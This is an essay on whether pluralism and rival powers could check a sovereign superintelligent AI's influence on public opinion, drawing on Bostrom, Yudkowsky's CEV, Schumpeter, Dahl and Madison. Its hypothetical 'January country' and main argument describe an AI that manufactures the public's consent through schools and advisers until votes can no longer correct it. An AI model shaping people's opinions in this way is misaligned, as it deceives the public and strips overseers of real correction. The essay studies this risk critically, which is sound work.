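# Rival powers and pluralism as a check on how a sovereign AI could shape human opinion

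## Sovereign AI, deference to human reflection, and the main argument

In political theory, pluralism is the condition in which a society has many independent centres of power, such as parties, courts, churches, firms, unions and newspapers. It is also the theory that this condition keeps power in check. Part of the theory concerns public opinion. A government that rests on consent needs people's approval, and it helps produce that approval by running schools, publishing statistics, making speeches and granting or withholding interviews. In a democracy, many others, such as opposition parties and hostile newspapers, also try to influence voters. They have their own aims and don't stop when the government would like them to.

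Political theorists have long disagreed about how much this competition limits any one power's influence on opinion. The same problem arises in writing on artificial intelligence. Some writers expect superintelligent machines, meaning machines that far outdo people at nearly every intellectual task, and some have proposed letting such a machine act on its own authority while being guided by what people think. If no rival could reach the public with anything near the machine's skill, it is not obvious what would limit its influence on people's thinking, or what their approval of it would then be worth.

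### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided powerful AI systems into "castes" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world by itself, pursuing objectives that may be long-term. If a city had terrible traffic, an oracle would supply a plan when asked, and the council could ignore it. A genie would rebuild the junctions on the council's order and then stop. A sovereign would decide for itself whether the traffic mattered more than the hospitals, and act on that decision without waiting for an order.

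The castes overlap more than their names suggest. Bostrom thinks each could more or less emulate the others, and the line between genie and sovereign is especially fine. A genie commanded to "make this a good city to live in" might act for a century before it needed another command. The castes do differ in oversight, the degree to which people keep a say in what the system does. *Superintelligence 15* lists some drawbacks of more oversight. People are slow, and a system that had to wait for them to understand every decision might lose out to one that didn't. A genie could preview its plans, but a preview helps little if the AI is wrong about what people value and doesn't know where it is wrong, since it won't know which details to point out. A genie may also depend on a single human, who may be a bad one. For these reasons, some people have defended the sovereign, even though it looks like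 the most alarming caste. The same choice appears in newer terms in beren's essay on obedience and alignment, which divides the possible aims for an aligned AI into obedience to human instructions and a set of ethical values that the AI itself embodies.

A *sovereign AI*, in the sense that matters for politics, is a superintelligent system that acts on its own authority over large matters without waiting for human orders. Bostrom's category, read literally, is much wider and would include an AI that did an ordinary office job without supervision.

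That definition doesn't specify whether a sovereign AI has rivals of comparable power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thought the main advantage of a singleton was that it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could also contain many agents with disparate goals, as a liberal state does. A sovereign AI with no comparable rival would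 be a singleton, or very nearly one, but several sovereign AIs that held one another in balance would not.

### Deference to human reflection

Whoever decides what a sovereign AI should aim at will probably get part of it wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the ancient Greeks. If they had built such an AI and programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in combat, and their descendants would have had to live with that choice. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first whose values needed no correction.

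This is why *deference to human reflection* is appealing. In this design, the AI corrects its goals according to what people conclude after thinking things over. The best-known early proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so giving him box A would respect his decision but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B.

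CEV applies the same approach to all of humanity, on much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want protection from a machine that would turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should provide the protection and not intervene on toppings. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

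Yudkowsky meant this procedure as a starting point. It would determine, among other things, what procedure people would prefer to it, and could then rewrite or replace itself. "If we scream, the rules change," he wrote, and he wanted this to apply to screams the AI could foresee as well. He considered adding a Last Judge, one person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and either approve or reject it. He also expected a gradual handover, in which a direct vote could settle matters once people's actual decisions had caught up with their extrapolated wishes. The reflection would therefore happen at first inside the AI's model of people, and only later in the people themselves.

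More recent work tends to favor consulting real people and open-ended revision. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV as a forerunner but drops the assumption that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Its target is a messy, evolving collection of actors with many goals. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that no closed formal statement of values will be enough as systems grow more capable and autonomous, and that the solution, if there is one, looks like an agent whose values develop under continuing social pressure. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds a "dynamic" problem, that the target changes over time, to the familiar ones of choosing a target and finding out what people want. These works concern AI systems generally and don't provide a design for a sovereign AI, but one built along these lines would keep consulting people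 and changing as they changed.

But people change partly because of the AI. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a two-way process, with a risk that contact with autonomous agents will lead people away from their own ideal values. Yudkowsky had already encountered a version of this problem with CEV, whose output he called "one of the major forces shaping the future". What people will value depends on what the AI does, which is supposed to depend on what people will value, and he admitted that he was still working out how to order the calculation to avoid an infinite loop. He also guessed that a CEV would hurt people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. Arbital gives a similar reason for not simply having the AI predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years: "the AI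 itself impacts this".

### A question every January

A sovereign AI could govern a country and ask every adult each January whether its main policy is right, counting the answers honestly and changing course if most people say no. The same AI might also run the schools, write most of the news and provide everyone with a personal adviser, which people consult about their health, their money and how to answer the January question. This could happen without anyone planning to build a propaganda machine, if the AI taught and explained better than the alternatives and people stopped using them.

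Suppose the AI wants to move everyone off a stretch of low-lying coast. At first 60 per cent of the country objects, so the AI shelves the plan. It still believes the plan is right, and its teachers and advisers say so to anyone who asks. If one in ten of the remaining objectors changes their mind each year, the share who object falls to 54 per cent after one year and just under 49 per cent after two, and the plan goes ahead with the public's approval.

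That approval is hard to interpret. People may have looked at the flood maps and reconsidered, which is the kind of correction the design was meant to allow. Or the same schools and advisers might have persuaded them to accept any plan the AI favoured. The approval figure would be the same in both cases. Suppose people left to themselves would approve 90% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones. Their approval would then triple the odds that a plan is sound. If, after some years of the AI's teaching, they would approve 98% of sound plans and 96% of unsound ones, their approval would raise those odds by only about 2%, and the AI would learn almost nothing by asking.

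This requires no lies or bad intent. Choosing which flood goes into the syllabus, or which worry the adviser raises first, is enough, and somebody has to make those choices.

*Manufactured consent* is approval of an authority that the authority has produced through its own influence on opinion. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described something similar in ordinary democracies, a manufactured will. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) considers a milder case, in which language models help citizens deliberate, but raises a similar worry that a system that manufactures consensus through persuasion may get agreement without the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. Its proposed remedies include human checks on what the AI writes, several options instead of one recommendation, and optional assistance. But in the January country, the AI itself would be drafting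 the options and training the checkers.

### The main argument

The worry behind the January example applies to any authority that rests on consent. Set out in steps, it makes the main argument:

1. An authority that rests on consent can shape the opinions behind that consent.
2. In human polities this shaping stays within bounds.
3. It stays within bounds only because rival powers shape opinion too.
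4. A sovereign AI would face no rival of comparable strength.
5. So its shaping of opinion would have no bound, and human approval could not correct it.

A rival source of opinion here means a person, body or system that has its own goals, can reach the same public, and that the authority cannot silence or steer. Its strength is comparable if it has enough skill, information and reach for its message to offset the authority's. A dissident with forty readers is a rival but lacks comparable strength, while a newspaper that the authority secretly owns is not a rival, because the authority can steer it.

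Hardly anyone denies that authorities can shape the opinions they depend on (1). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how voters keep a government aligned with them because they can remove it, and how those in power can align the people in turn, for instance by restricting their speech. People disagree mostly about how large the effect is. The claim that it stays within bounds (2) has critics in media studies. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) that American news media, though private and formally free, rally support for the interests that dominate government and business. If they are right, the effect is less limited than it looks, and a large number of newspapers is poor evidence of real rivalry.

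The claim about rivals (3) draws on the pluralist tradition of James Madison and Robert Dahl, though neither stated it so strongly. People who think the public is hard to fool even without an opposition are likely to disagree with it. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that most attempts at mass persuasion fail, including much of the propaganda in dictatorships.

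Forecasters of AI disagree about whether a sovereign AI would lack a comparable rival (4). Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted expert views into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, because AI that automates AI research would let even a small lead grow until nobody could catch up. The "extinction" camp has similar expectations about speed and power, but also expects humanity to lose control of the AI. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over many human tasks but never to enable one actor to prevail over all the others, so anyone in that camp should reject (4). The dominance view supports the main argument's claim that a sovereign AI would have unmatched strength, but it assumes that the winning state or company keeps its AI under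 control, whereas a sovereign AI takes no orders.

Defenders of CEV can reply to (5) that the AI should consult what people would think under better conditions, so its influence on what they actually think does not harm the guidance. Others may hope that the AI would deliberately preserve rivals. Bostrom allowed that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside itself, though he also thought that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanent. On the other side, Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applied six tests from political theory and AI safety, including accountability and openness to correction, to a hypothetical superintelligent authority of limited scope, which failed four of them. Rost argues that checks which operate independently on a human institution, such as a central bank, begin to degrade together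 when the authority is far more capable than its overseers, because every check relies on the same capacity for oversight. This analysis is conceptual and not experimental, but it gives some reason to doubt that other checks would make up for a worthless vote.

The argument depends heavily on the word "only" in (3). If rivals are just one of several limits on what rulers can get people to believe, alongside, say, first-hand experience of prices and wars, then removing rivals leaves the other limits in place. In that case (5) weakens to the claim that a sovereign AI would have more influence over opinion than human governments have had, which might still be alarming but is much weaker than "no bound". "Only" also has to be true of a sovereign AI as well as of human rulers. Even if rivals are the only thing that has ever restrained human rulers, a sovereign AI might have a restraint that no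 human ruler had, such as a dependable aim of leaving people's opinions alone, if its builders knew how to give it one. The main argument doesn't need rivals to be sufficient, however. (3) could still be true of a country with a dozen competing parties and a badly misled public, so long as nothing except rivalry could have kept the government's own influence in check.

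## What manufactured consent is and how it could be recognised

The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He had written propaganda leaflets for the US Army in the First World War, and he thought psychology and modern communications had greatly improved leaders' old skill at winning agreement. Herman and Chomsky later took the title of *Manufacturing Consent* from him.

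Lippmann's leaders had to win the public over, but Schumpeter (2006) doubted that the public had a will of its own on most national questions. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, first published in 1942, he argued that people have likes and complaints about foreign policy but put less disciplined effort into it than into a game of bridge. He thought this allowed groups with an agenda, whether professional politicians, business interests or idealists, to shape the will of the people and, "within very wide limits", even create it.

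He wrote that they do it the way advertisers do, with pleasant associations, constant repetition and silence about awkward facts. But advertisers face a check that politicians mostly escape. Smokers can try a cigarette, and in the long run a picture of a pretty girl won't keep a bad one selling. Nobody can try out a war cheaply and at leisure, and even after a policy has been carried out, it is hard to tell what it did.

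Schumpeter thought people could judge well what they knew at first hand. Housewives are hard to fool about food, and a grocer can hold a defensible view on street cleaning. Voters also react promptly when their own money is at stake. Even in national politics, he granted that Lincoln had a point about the impossibility of fooling all the people all the time. But he worried that people might see the truth too late, as when a public sees through the case for a war ten years after fighting it. History is a succession of short-run situations, any of which can change the course of events for good.

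Later writers have disagreed about how much of democracy survives if citizens are as ignorant and suggestible as Schumpeter supposed. Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, argues that some popular control of policy would still be possible. *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* (2017) concedes that people's preferences are too easy to manipulate for mass democracy to carry out a common will, and relies instead on constitutional limits and people's power to contest what rulers do.

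### What counts as "produced"

Manufactured consent can be defined as approval that an authority's own influence has produced, but it is hard to say how much influence counts as producing it. Any government that runs schools helps form its citizens' approval, so on a loose reading nearly all consent is manufactured. Schumpeter admitted in a footnote that even the wants he called genuine came from past influences, including propaganda, and he fell back on common sense to tell genuine wants from manufactured ones.

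On a narrower reading, an authority has manufactured people's approval if its influence would have secured that approval whether or not the authority deserved it. This is a matter of degree. In the January country, little of the approval was manufactured in this sense while people still rejected most unsound plans. Once they approved almost everything, nearly all of their approval was manufactured, even if the AI's plans were excellent throughout.

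On this reading, education need not manufacture consent. A pupil who learns arithmetic at a state school can use it to check the state's budget. Honest persuasion doesn't manufacture consent either, because it depends on reasons that would have been hard to find if the claim were false. *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (Hochschild, 2012) reports that about half of Americans linked smoking to cancer in 1960, and nearly all did by 1990. The government's health warnings, which came out almost every year from 1964, probably caused much of this change. But the tobacco companies had every reason to look for mistakes in the warnings, and the government would have had a hard time persuading people if cigarettes had been harmless.

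Egidi's *An Evolutionary Interpretation of Schumpeter's Theory of Democracy* (2024) warns of hidden persuasion, which citizens can't examine rationally. Concealment is a useful warning sign, though consent can be manufactured without it. Schumpeter described selective information as "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth", but a teacher can select information without meaning to deceive anyone.

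Coerced silence differs from manufactured consent. People who praise a ruler out of fear haven't consented, and a ballot they trusted to be secret would often show it. Adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit what they can get, are harder to distinguish from manufactured ones. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster compared them to the fox's belief that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A tenant who has never seen a landlord lose in court may stop wanting to sue. The tenant's contentment is sincere and suits the landlord, but nobody had to persuade the tenant of anything. Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately cause this kind of resignation.

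### A popular prince

Suppose a prince has governed a mountain country for thirty years. In a secret ballot, 92 per cent of his subjects sincerely say they approve of him. He hasn't locked up any dissidents. His ministry runs the schools and the only radio station. His proudest achievement is a dam that flooded an upland valley and sent its four thousand inhabitants to live in the towns. It is not obvious whether he has manufactured his subjects' approval.

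One way to recognise manufactured consent is to ask whether people would still hold their opinions if they knew more. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller defined elite domination as elites leading citizens to hold opinions they would not hold if they knew the best available information and analysis. Merely following elites is not domination by this definition. Zaller explained why with a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where ordinary people are too busy to study policy and leave it to specialists. The specialists' outlooks are as varied as the public's, and each citizen follows the specialists who share his or her own. If the specialists do their work honestly, citizens end up with roughly the opinions they would have reached by studying the questions themselves. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller withdrew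 the parable as an account of American politics, but the definition can be used without it.

To apply it to the prince, someone would have to show his subjects the dam's accounts and what became of the valley people, and then ask them again. Researchers do something similar when they bring citizens together to deliberate. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, describe the aim as moving people towards their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. James Fishkin, one of the paper's authors, has run many such events with briefing papers that people on opposing sides check for balance, but the prince's country has no opposing side to check them.

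In the months around the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Americans believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, according to surveys that Hochschild cites, although a UN inspector had publicly concluded that it most likely did not. By November, over half thought that President Bush was lying or hiding important things he knew. This looks like elite domination by Zaller's definition, but people could recognise it because the inspectors didn't work for the president. Hochschild's other examples include eugenics and racial science, which American leaders promoted in the early twentieth century and most of the public accepted. Many of the experts were eugenicists, so a citizen who had conscientiously read the leading authorities might have come away more convinced. If every engineer in the prince's country trained at his academy, the best available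 analysis of the dam may mislead citizens in the same way.

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test based on where the approval came from. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) starts from the idea that a state must offer each of its subjects a justification of its power, because otherwise it is just one group terrorising another. Sparta openly treated the Helots, its enslaved population, as enemies, which Williams regarded as a kind of internal warfare. But a state can also drill people into accepting its justification. Williams therefore adopted what he called the critical theory principle, that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified.

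Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets the fault as circular reasoning. If people believe a system is just on the word of their instructors, and trust those instructors only because the instructors belong to the system, they have no evidence for either belief. They would need some independent way of assessing the instructors.

The prince's subjects probably fail this test, since his compulsory schools taught nearly all of them to admire the dam, though some of them also like having electricity. Williams conceded that the hard part was deciding what counts as "produced by" coercive power. In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he had considered the case where somebody's power is the *sole* reason that a person accepts a claim. A test limited to that case would not rule out the approval of subjects who have electricity, because they have another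 reason to accept the dam. Aytac also thinks the principle can condemn too much. Some citizens may accept their state's authority because its treatment of outsiders flatters their own group. Their reasoning is circular, but the state hasn't coerced them.

The word "coercive" also matters for AI, because people choose to consult a personal adviser, whereas children have to go to school. If people in the January country consult the AI because its advice is good, their approval may pass the test as Williams worded it in 2005. The 2002 wording, which mentions only somebody's power, would apply to them more easily.

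Early studies of power looked at who won open disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful also control the agenda and can keep a grievance from getting a hearing (Lukes, 2012). In *Power*, first published in 1974, the social theorist Steven Lukes (2021) added a third dimension, the power to shape what people want so that they have no grievance to raise. He called preventing conflict in this way "the most effective and insidious use of power" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Lukes on power*, 2010). It can leave a latent conflict between what the powerful want and the real interests of the people who go along with them. Coerced silence can also become sincere consent over time. Lukes quotes an account of local politics in which people are made to obey through methods that include threats and the loss of a job, but obedience eventually becomes habitual and the ordinary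 person is "willing" for things to continue.

The phrase "real interests" invites suspicion because whoever defines those interests can overrule what people say they want. Lukes argued in 1974 that people must identify their own interests, choosing with some autonomy and, in particular, independently of the power in question. His best evidence came from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who had compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with badly polluted air. East Chicago, where several steel companies operated, passed a pollution law in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and dominated, did not pass one until 1962, and Crenson found that for years the company's reputation alone had kept the issue from coming up. East Chicago gave Lukes a rough idea of what people in Gary might have demanded without U.S. Steel, but there is no similar country to compare with the prince's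 mountain country.

So whichever test one uses, the prince's popularity has to be judged by somebody whose views he didn't shape. Nobody is free of all influence, and Schumpeter thought that citizens whom every political group left alone would still give in to prejudice and impulse. But a foreign engineer or an old woman who remembers the valley would do, even though both may be biased in other ways. After a sovereign AI had taught everyone for two or three generations, there might be nobody left whose views it hadn't shaped. The AI could try to work out what people would think if they were better informed, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which resembles Zaller's definition in this respect, but it would then be the only judge of whether it had manufactured their consent.

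### Dahl's reply to Mills

Critics of a popular government can always say that it manufactured its popularity, and it is hard to see what would prove them wrong. Dahl made this complaint about the sociologist C. Wright Mills in the 1950s. Mills had argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the heads of the large corporations, the executive branch and the military made whatever big national decisions the United States made. The members of this small group had similar backgrounds and knew that they had interests in common. According to Domhoff's *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research* (2007), Mills relied on who held the wealth and the top posts, and didn't study the decisions themselves.

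*A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (Dahl, 1958) objects that a theory of a ruling elite can take a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to rule it, a believer can suppose that hidden leaders stand behind them, and if those don't rule either, that others stand behind *them*. Dahl proposed that the theorist should have to say exactly who is in the elite, find a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite wanted something different from other groups, and show that the elite regularly got its way. He thought it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that Mills had not seriously tried to examine specific cases.

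Dahl recognised that Mills's defenders could reply that the elite might influence people's ideas so much that they no longer disagree with it, leaving no contested decisions to sample. He called this a false consensus. If the consensus is perpetual and unbreakable, the elite and the public never want different things, and there is no conceivable way to determine who rules whom. A public with a perfectly obedient government would look the same. If the consensus sometimes breaks, one group must at those points start and veto proposals while the rest only respond. Researchers can find those points by studying decisions on taxes, welfare, military policy and the like. So a theorist who claims that the consensus is false still has to run something like Dahl's test.

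Domhoff thinks the test is much harder to run than Dahl supposed, because politicians obscure what they do and the relevant papers may stay closed for years. He re-examined New Haven, the city Dahl had studied, using Dahl's own interviews as well as documents that had been unavailable at the time, and concluded that landowners and their allies dominated the city after all. Lukes objects more fundamentally that a researcher who studies only open disagreements will miss the ones that somebody prevented. Neither objection supports a theory of permanent, undetectable control, since Domhoff found evidence in an archive and Lukes found it by comparing neighbouring cities.

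An unbreakable consensus would be undetectable, but this matters little for human elites because they don't seem to achieve one. Their members die, lose wars and quarrel. Hochschild recounts that most Americans supported the Vietnam War for years while their leaders were united behind it, and that much of the public turned against it once the leaders divided. Dahl could reasonably assume that no elite had an unbreakable consensus and study the other cases.

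With a sovereign AI, the case might actually occur. The AI wouldn't grow old, might have no colleagues to fall out with, and could notice people's doubts and answer them before they spread. In the January country, most people objected to the coastal plan at first, so anyone applying Dahl's test could have seen the AI propose something and the public come round. After thirty more years of the same schools and advisers, there might be no objectors at the start, and so no disagreements for the test to examine. An AI that faithfully followed human reflection would then leave the same public record as one that had shaped that reflection to suit itself. Dahl's point that nobody could tell the ruler from the ruled was a good reply to Mills, but if the AI is meant to defer to human reflection, people need to be able to tell the two apart.

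The AI's builders might instead be able to look inside the machine, for example at how it chose the syllabus, much as Domhoff went through the New Haven mayor's papers. This could provide real evidence, as long as they hadn't learned from the AI what to look for.

### What "bounded" means

According to the main argument, an authority in a human polity can shape opinion only within bounds. It is more useful to define those bounds by which measures the authority could win enough support for than by whether approval ever reaches 100 per cent, since an authority that needs 51 would not care about the latter. Suppose a government needs a majority, and its best campaign can add 15 points to the support for any measure. It can carry a measure that 40 per cent of people would otherwise support, but not one that only 30 per cent would.

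An authority's shaping of opinion is *bounded* if some conduct is so bad that people would refuse to approve of it, whatever the authority taught or told them, and would refuse early enough to affect what happens. Let A(c, m) be the share of people who approve of conduct c after the authority uses means of influence m. The shaping is bounded if, for some bad conduct c, A(c, m) stays below the share the authority needs whatever m it uses. Otherwise, it is unbounded.

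The definition includes "in time" because of Schumpeter's point about the long run. "Bad" has to mean bad by some standard that the authority didn't form. Otherwise, the authority could satisfy the definition by teaching people to object only to things it never intended to do.

A bound on influence can be very loose. If the prince could flood three more valleys without losing his majority but couldn't double the price of bread, his influence would be bounded, but the bound wouldn't protect people living in the valleys.

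## Madison on divided government and many factions

The prince's dam pleased most of his subjects at the expense of four thousand others. James Madison, who helped draft the United States Constitution, thought popular governments often went wrong in this way, because a majority could vote to take what it wanted. He also worried about officials who took powers that nobody had given them. He proposed a mechanism against each danger in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to urge New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Both mechanisms affect how easily a government could persuade the public, though he didn't design either to prevent it.

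### Ambition against ambition

Madison didn't think a written rule that Congress makes the laws and the president carries them out would stop officials who wanted to break it. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he proposed giving the people in each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others.

Suppose Congress passes a bill that lets a committee of its own members decide whom to prosecute. The president can resist by vetoing it, and he has a motive to do so because the bill would take away some of his power. He needn't care about liberty, and the next president would probably object just as strongly. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." This wouldn't work if presidents owed their jobs or salaries to Congress, so Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing and paying the members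 of the others. He allowed an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and, once in a permanent post, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

The Constitution also divides power between the states and the federal government, and Madison expected the two to control each other.

Madison regarded these arrangements as "auxiliary precautions" and a government's dependence on the people as the primary control on it. An authority that could produce the people's approval for itself would escape that primary control, leaving only the auxiliary ones.

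### The large republic

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest is opposed to other people's rights or to the good of the whole community. He was mainly concerned with majority factions, because voters can defeat a minority faction at the polls.

Madison thought it impracticable to prevent factions by giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests. He argued that people will disagree as long as they are free to think for themselves, because their reasoning is fallible and self-love affects their opinions. They also differ in their ability to acquire property, and he thought unequal property was the most common and durable source of faction.

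Since Madison couldn't remove the causes of faction, he proposed to control its effects through a large country: "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests." One of his examples of faction was the demand for paper money, which debtors liked because they could repay their loans in currency that was losing value.

Suppose each state has a 25 per cent chance of having a paper-money majority, independently of the others. If five such states form a union with one vote each, the paper-money party has to win three of them to control it, and the chance of that is about 10 per cent. In a union of thirteen it has to win seven, and the chance is about 2.4 per cent.

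These figures assume that the states decide independently. Suppose instead that a writer read in all thirteen states has a one in five chance of advocating paper money. If he does, each state has a 75 per cent chance of adopting it, and if he doesn't, each has a 12.5 per cent chance. A single state's overall risk is still 25 per cent, but the union's risk is now nearly 20 per cent. One persuader who reaches everybody can undo most of the protection that the union's size provides.

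Size also protects people only against measures that most states would probably reject. If each of the thirteen states, deciding separately, had a 60 per cent chance of adopting paper money, a union that followed the majority of states would adopt it about 77 per cent of the time.

Madison added that even when a majority shared an unjust motive, its members would find it harder in a large country to discover their strength and act together. He also argued that people who know their purpose is dishonourable trust each other less as their numbers grow. This second argument is probably weak, since most debtors presumably thought they had a good case. Distance would also equally hinder people with a fair complaint against the government.

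Madison also hoped that large constituencies would make it harder for unworthy candidates to win by "the vicious arts". He had experience of these, because he lost an election in Virginia in 1777 after declining to buy the voters drinks. Buying drinks for ten times as many voters costs ten times as much, but printing a speech for ten times as many readers costs much less than that, so a large electorate is better protected against bribery than against persuasion.

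### Madison on opinion

Thomas Jefferson's draft constitution for Virginia would have let any two of the three branches of government, each by a two-thirds vote, call a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. The public would then have settled disputes between the branches. *The Federalist 49* (1788), which most scholars attribute to Madison, accepts such appeals to the public on great occasions but rejects them as the regular remedy.

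Madison objected partly because two branches could combine against the third, but he worried more that the contest for public opinion would be unequal. Legislators are numerous, live all over the country and are friends or relatives of many of its most influential people, while few citizens know a judge. The legislators would usually persuade the public, then win seats in the convention and judge their own case. So he thought rival powers needed roughly comparable strength as well as the freedom to address the same public.

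The same essay contains Madison's best-known remark on opinion, that "all governments rest on opinion". He added that how firmly people hold an opinion, and how far they act on it, depends heavily on how many others they *suppose* share it. He described human reason as "timid and cautious, when left alone". He saw some good in this. Outside a nation of philosophers, he thought, even the most rational government benefits from having the community's prejudices on its side. He also thought frequent appeals to the people would wear away the respect a government acquires with age.

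But if people's confidence depends on how many others they think agree with them, an authority can strengthen or weaken an opinion without arguing for or against it. Suppose the prince's radio station reports every evening that nearly everyone admires the dam. A woman who doubts its value may start to distrust her judgement and stop mentioning her doubts, and then her neighbour, who has doubts too, will think he is the only one.

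Madison returned to the subject in *Public Opinion*, a short essay that the *National Gazette* published in December 1791. By then he was leading the opposition to Hamilton's financial policies. *Madison v. Hamilton* (Sheehan, 2004) traces their quarrel partly to different views of public opinion, which Hamilton valued mainly as confidence in the government and Madison regarded as the true sovereign.

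Madison opened the essay by claiming that public opinion "sets bounds to every government". He added that the government must obey public opinion in some cases, but that where opinion is not fixed, "it may be influenced by the government". He thought that keeping this distinction in mind would settle many debates about how much respect a government owes to people's sentiments.

Madison's rule that a government must obey fixed opinions but may influence unfixed ones doesn't settle the case of the January country, where most people objected to the coastal plan until the AI's teaching persuaded enough of them to accept it. The obvious evidence that an opinion isn't fixed is that people change their minds, so an authority that succeeds in changing them can always say afterwards that the question was open. Madison offered no other test, and by this one a sufficiently persuasive authority might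 find very few opinions fixed.

In the essay, Madison also qualifies his earlier argument in favour of large countries. The larger the country, he wrote, the harder it is to find out its real opinion and the easier it is to counterfeit one. Individuals also feel less significant in a large country, which "may be unfavorable to liberty". He listed good roads, domestic trade, a free press, newspapers that circulate among the whole people, and representatives who travel back and forth as remedies, because anything that helps people exchange views has the same effect as making the country smaller.

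In 1787 Madison had counted on distance to keep the members of an unjust majority apart, but later he wanted people to be in touch with each other. Dahl, who returned to Madison late in his career in *James Madison: Republican or Democrat?* (2005), thought experience had changed Madison's mind. He describes how Madison came to think that a minority was the greater threat and that the majority had to organise a party to protect itself.

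The two aims conflict less if people have many newspapers. A single paper that everybody read could inform people about opinion in the rest of the country, but its editor could misrepresent that opinion, and the paper would be the common persuader that raised the union's risk to 20 per cent. With many papers, people in Georgia could learn that people in Massachusetts disagreed with them without both groups taking their views from the same writer.

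Madison went further in *British Government*, which the *National Gazette* published the following month. He wrote that Britain's balance between king and Parliament, so far as it was real, depended more on public opinion than on how the law distributed power. If the nation came to favour absolute monarchy, its representatives would soon surrender its liberty. An authority that could sway public opinion far enough might therefore not need to defeat the other branches of government, because people would let it abolish them.

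### What the mechanisms need

The separation of powers needs branches of roughly equal strength, but Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51* that it was "not possible" to give every branch an equal power of self-defence, because the legislature predominates in a republic. To correct the imbalance, he argued for splitting the legislature into two houses with different modes of election and strengthening the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto would be safe or sufficient, so he suggested an alliance between the president and the weaker house. A president, he thought, might be too timid to use the veto on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

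Madison was probably wrong about which branch would need restraining. Carey, in *The Separation of Powers in United States of America*, traces the later rise of the presidency. According to Ferejohn (2012), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further and argue that the old checks on the president are obsolete in a modern administrative state.

Officials also need opposed ambitions. Madison pointed out that people use rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives" throughout private and public affairs, and he explained how separate appointments and salaries would keep officials independent. But he assumed, without arguing for it, that they would identify with their branch. Members of Congress may care more about their party, and if the president leads it they have a reason to help him. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes criticised the orthodox view on these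 grounds in their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (described in NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*). In a lecture on the article, Pildes argued that the central competition in American government is between parties, not branches (summarised in NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*).

New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, written during Donald Trump's first term, argues that the notable clashes between Congress and the White House would not have happened if one party had controlled both. It acknowledges that the courts blocked some of Trump's plans, but attributes this mainly to liberal judges. That makes the courts weaker evidence for Madison's theory than they seem, though a judge with a permanent post can oppose a president without risking the job, whatever the judge's reasons.

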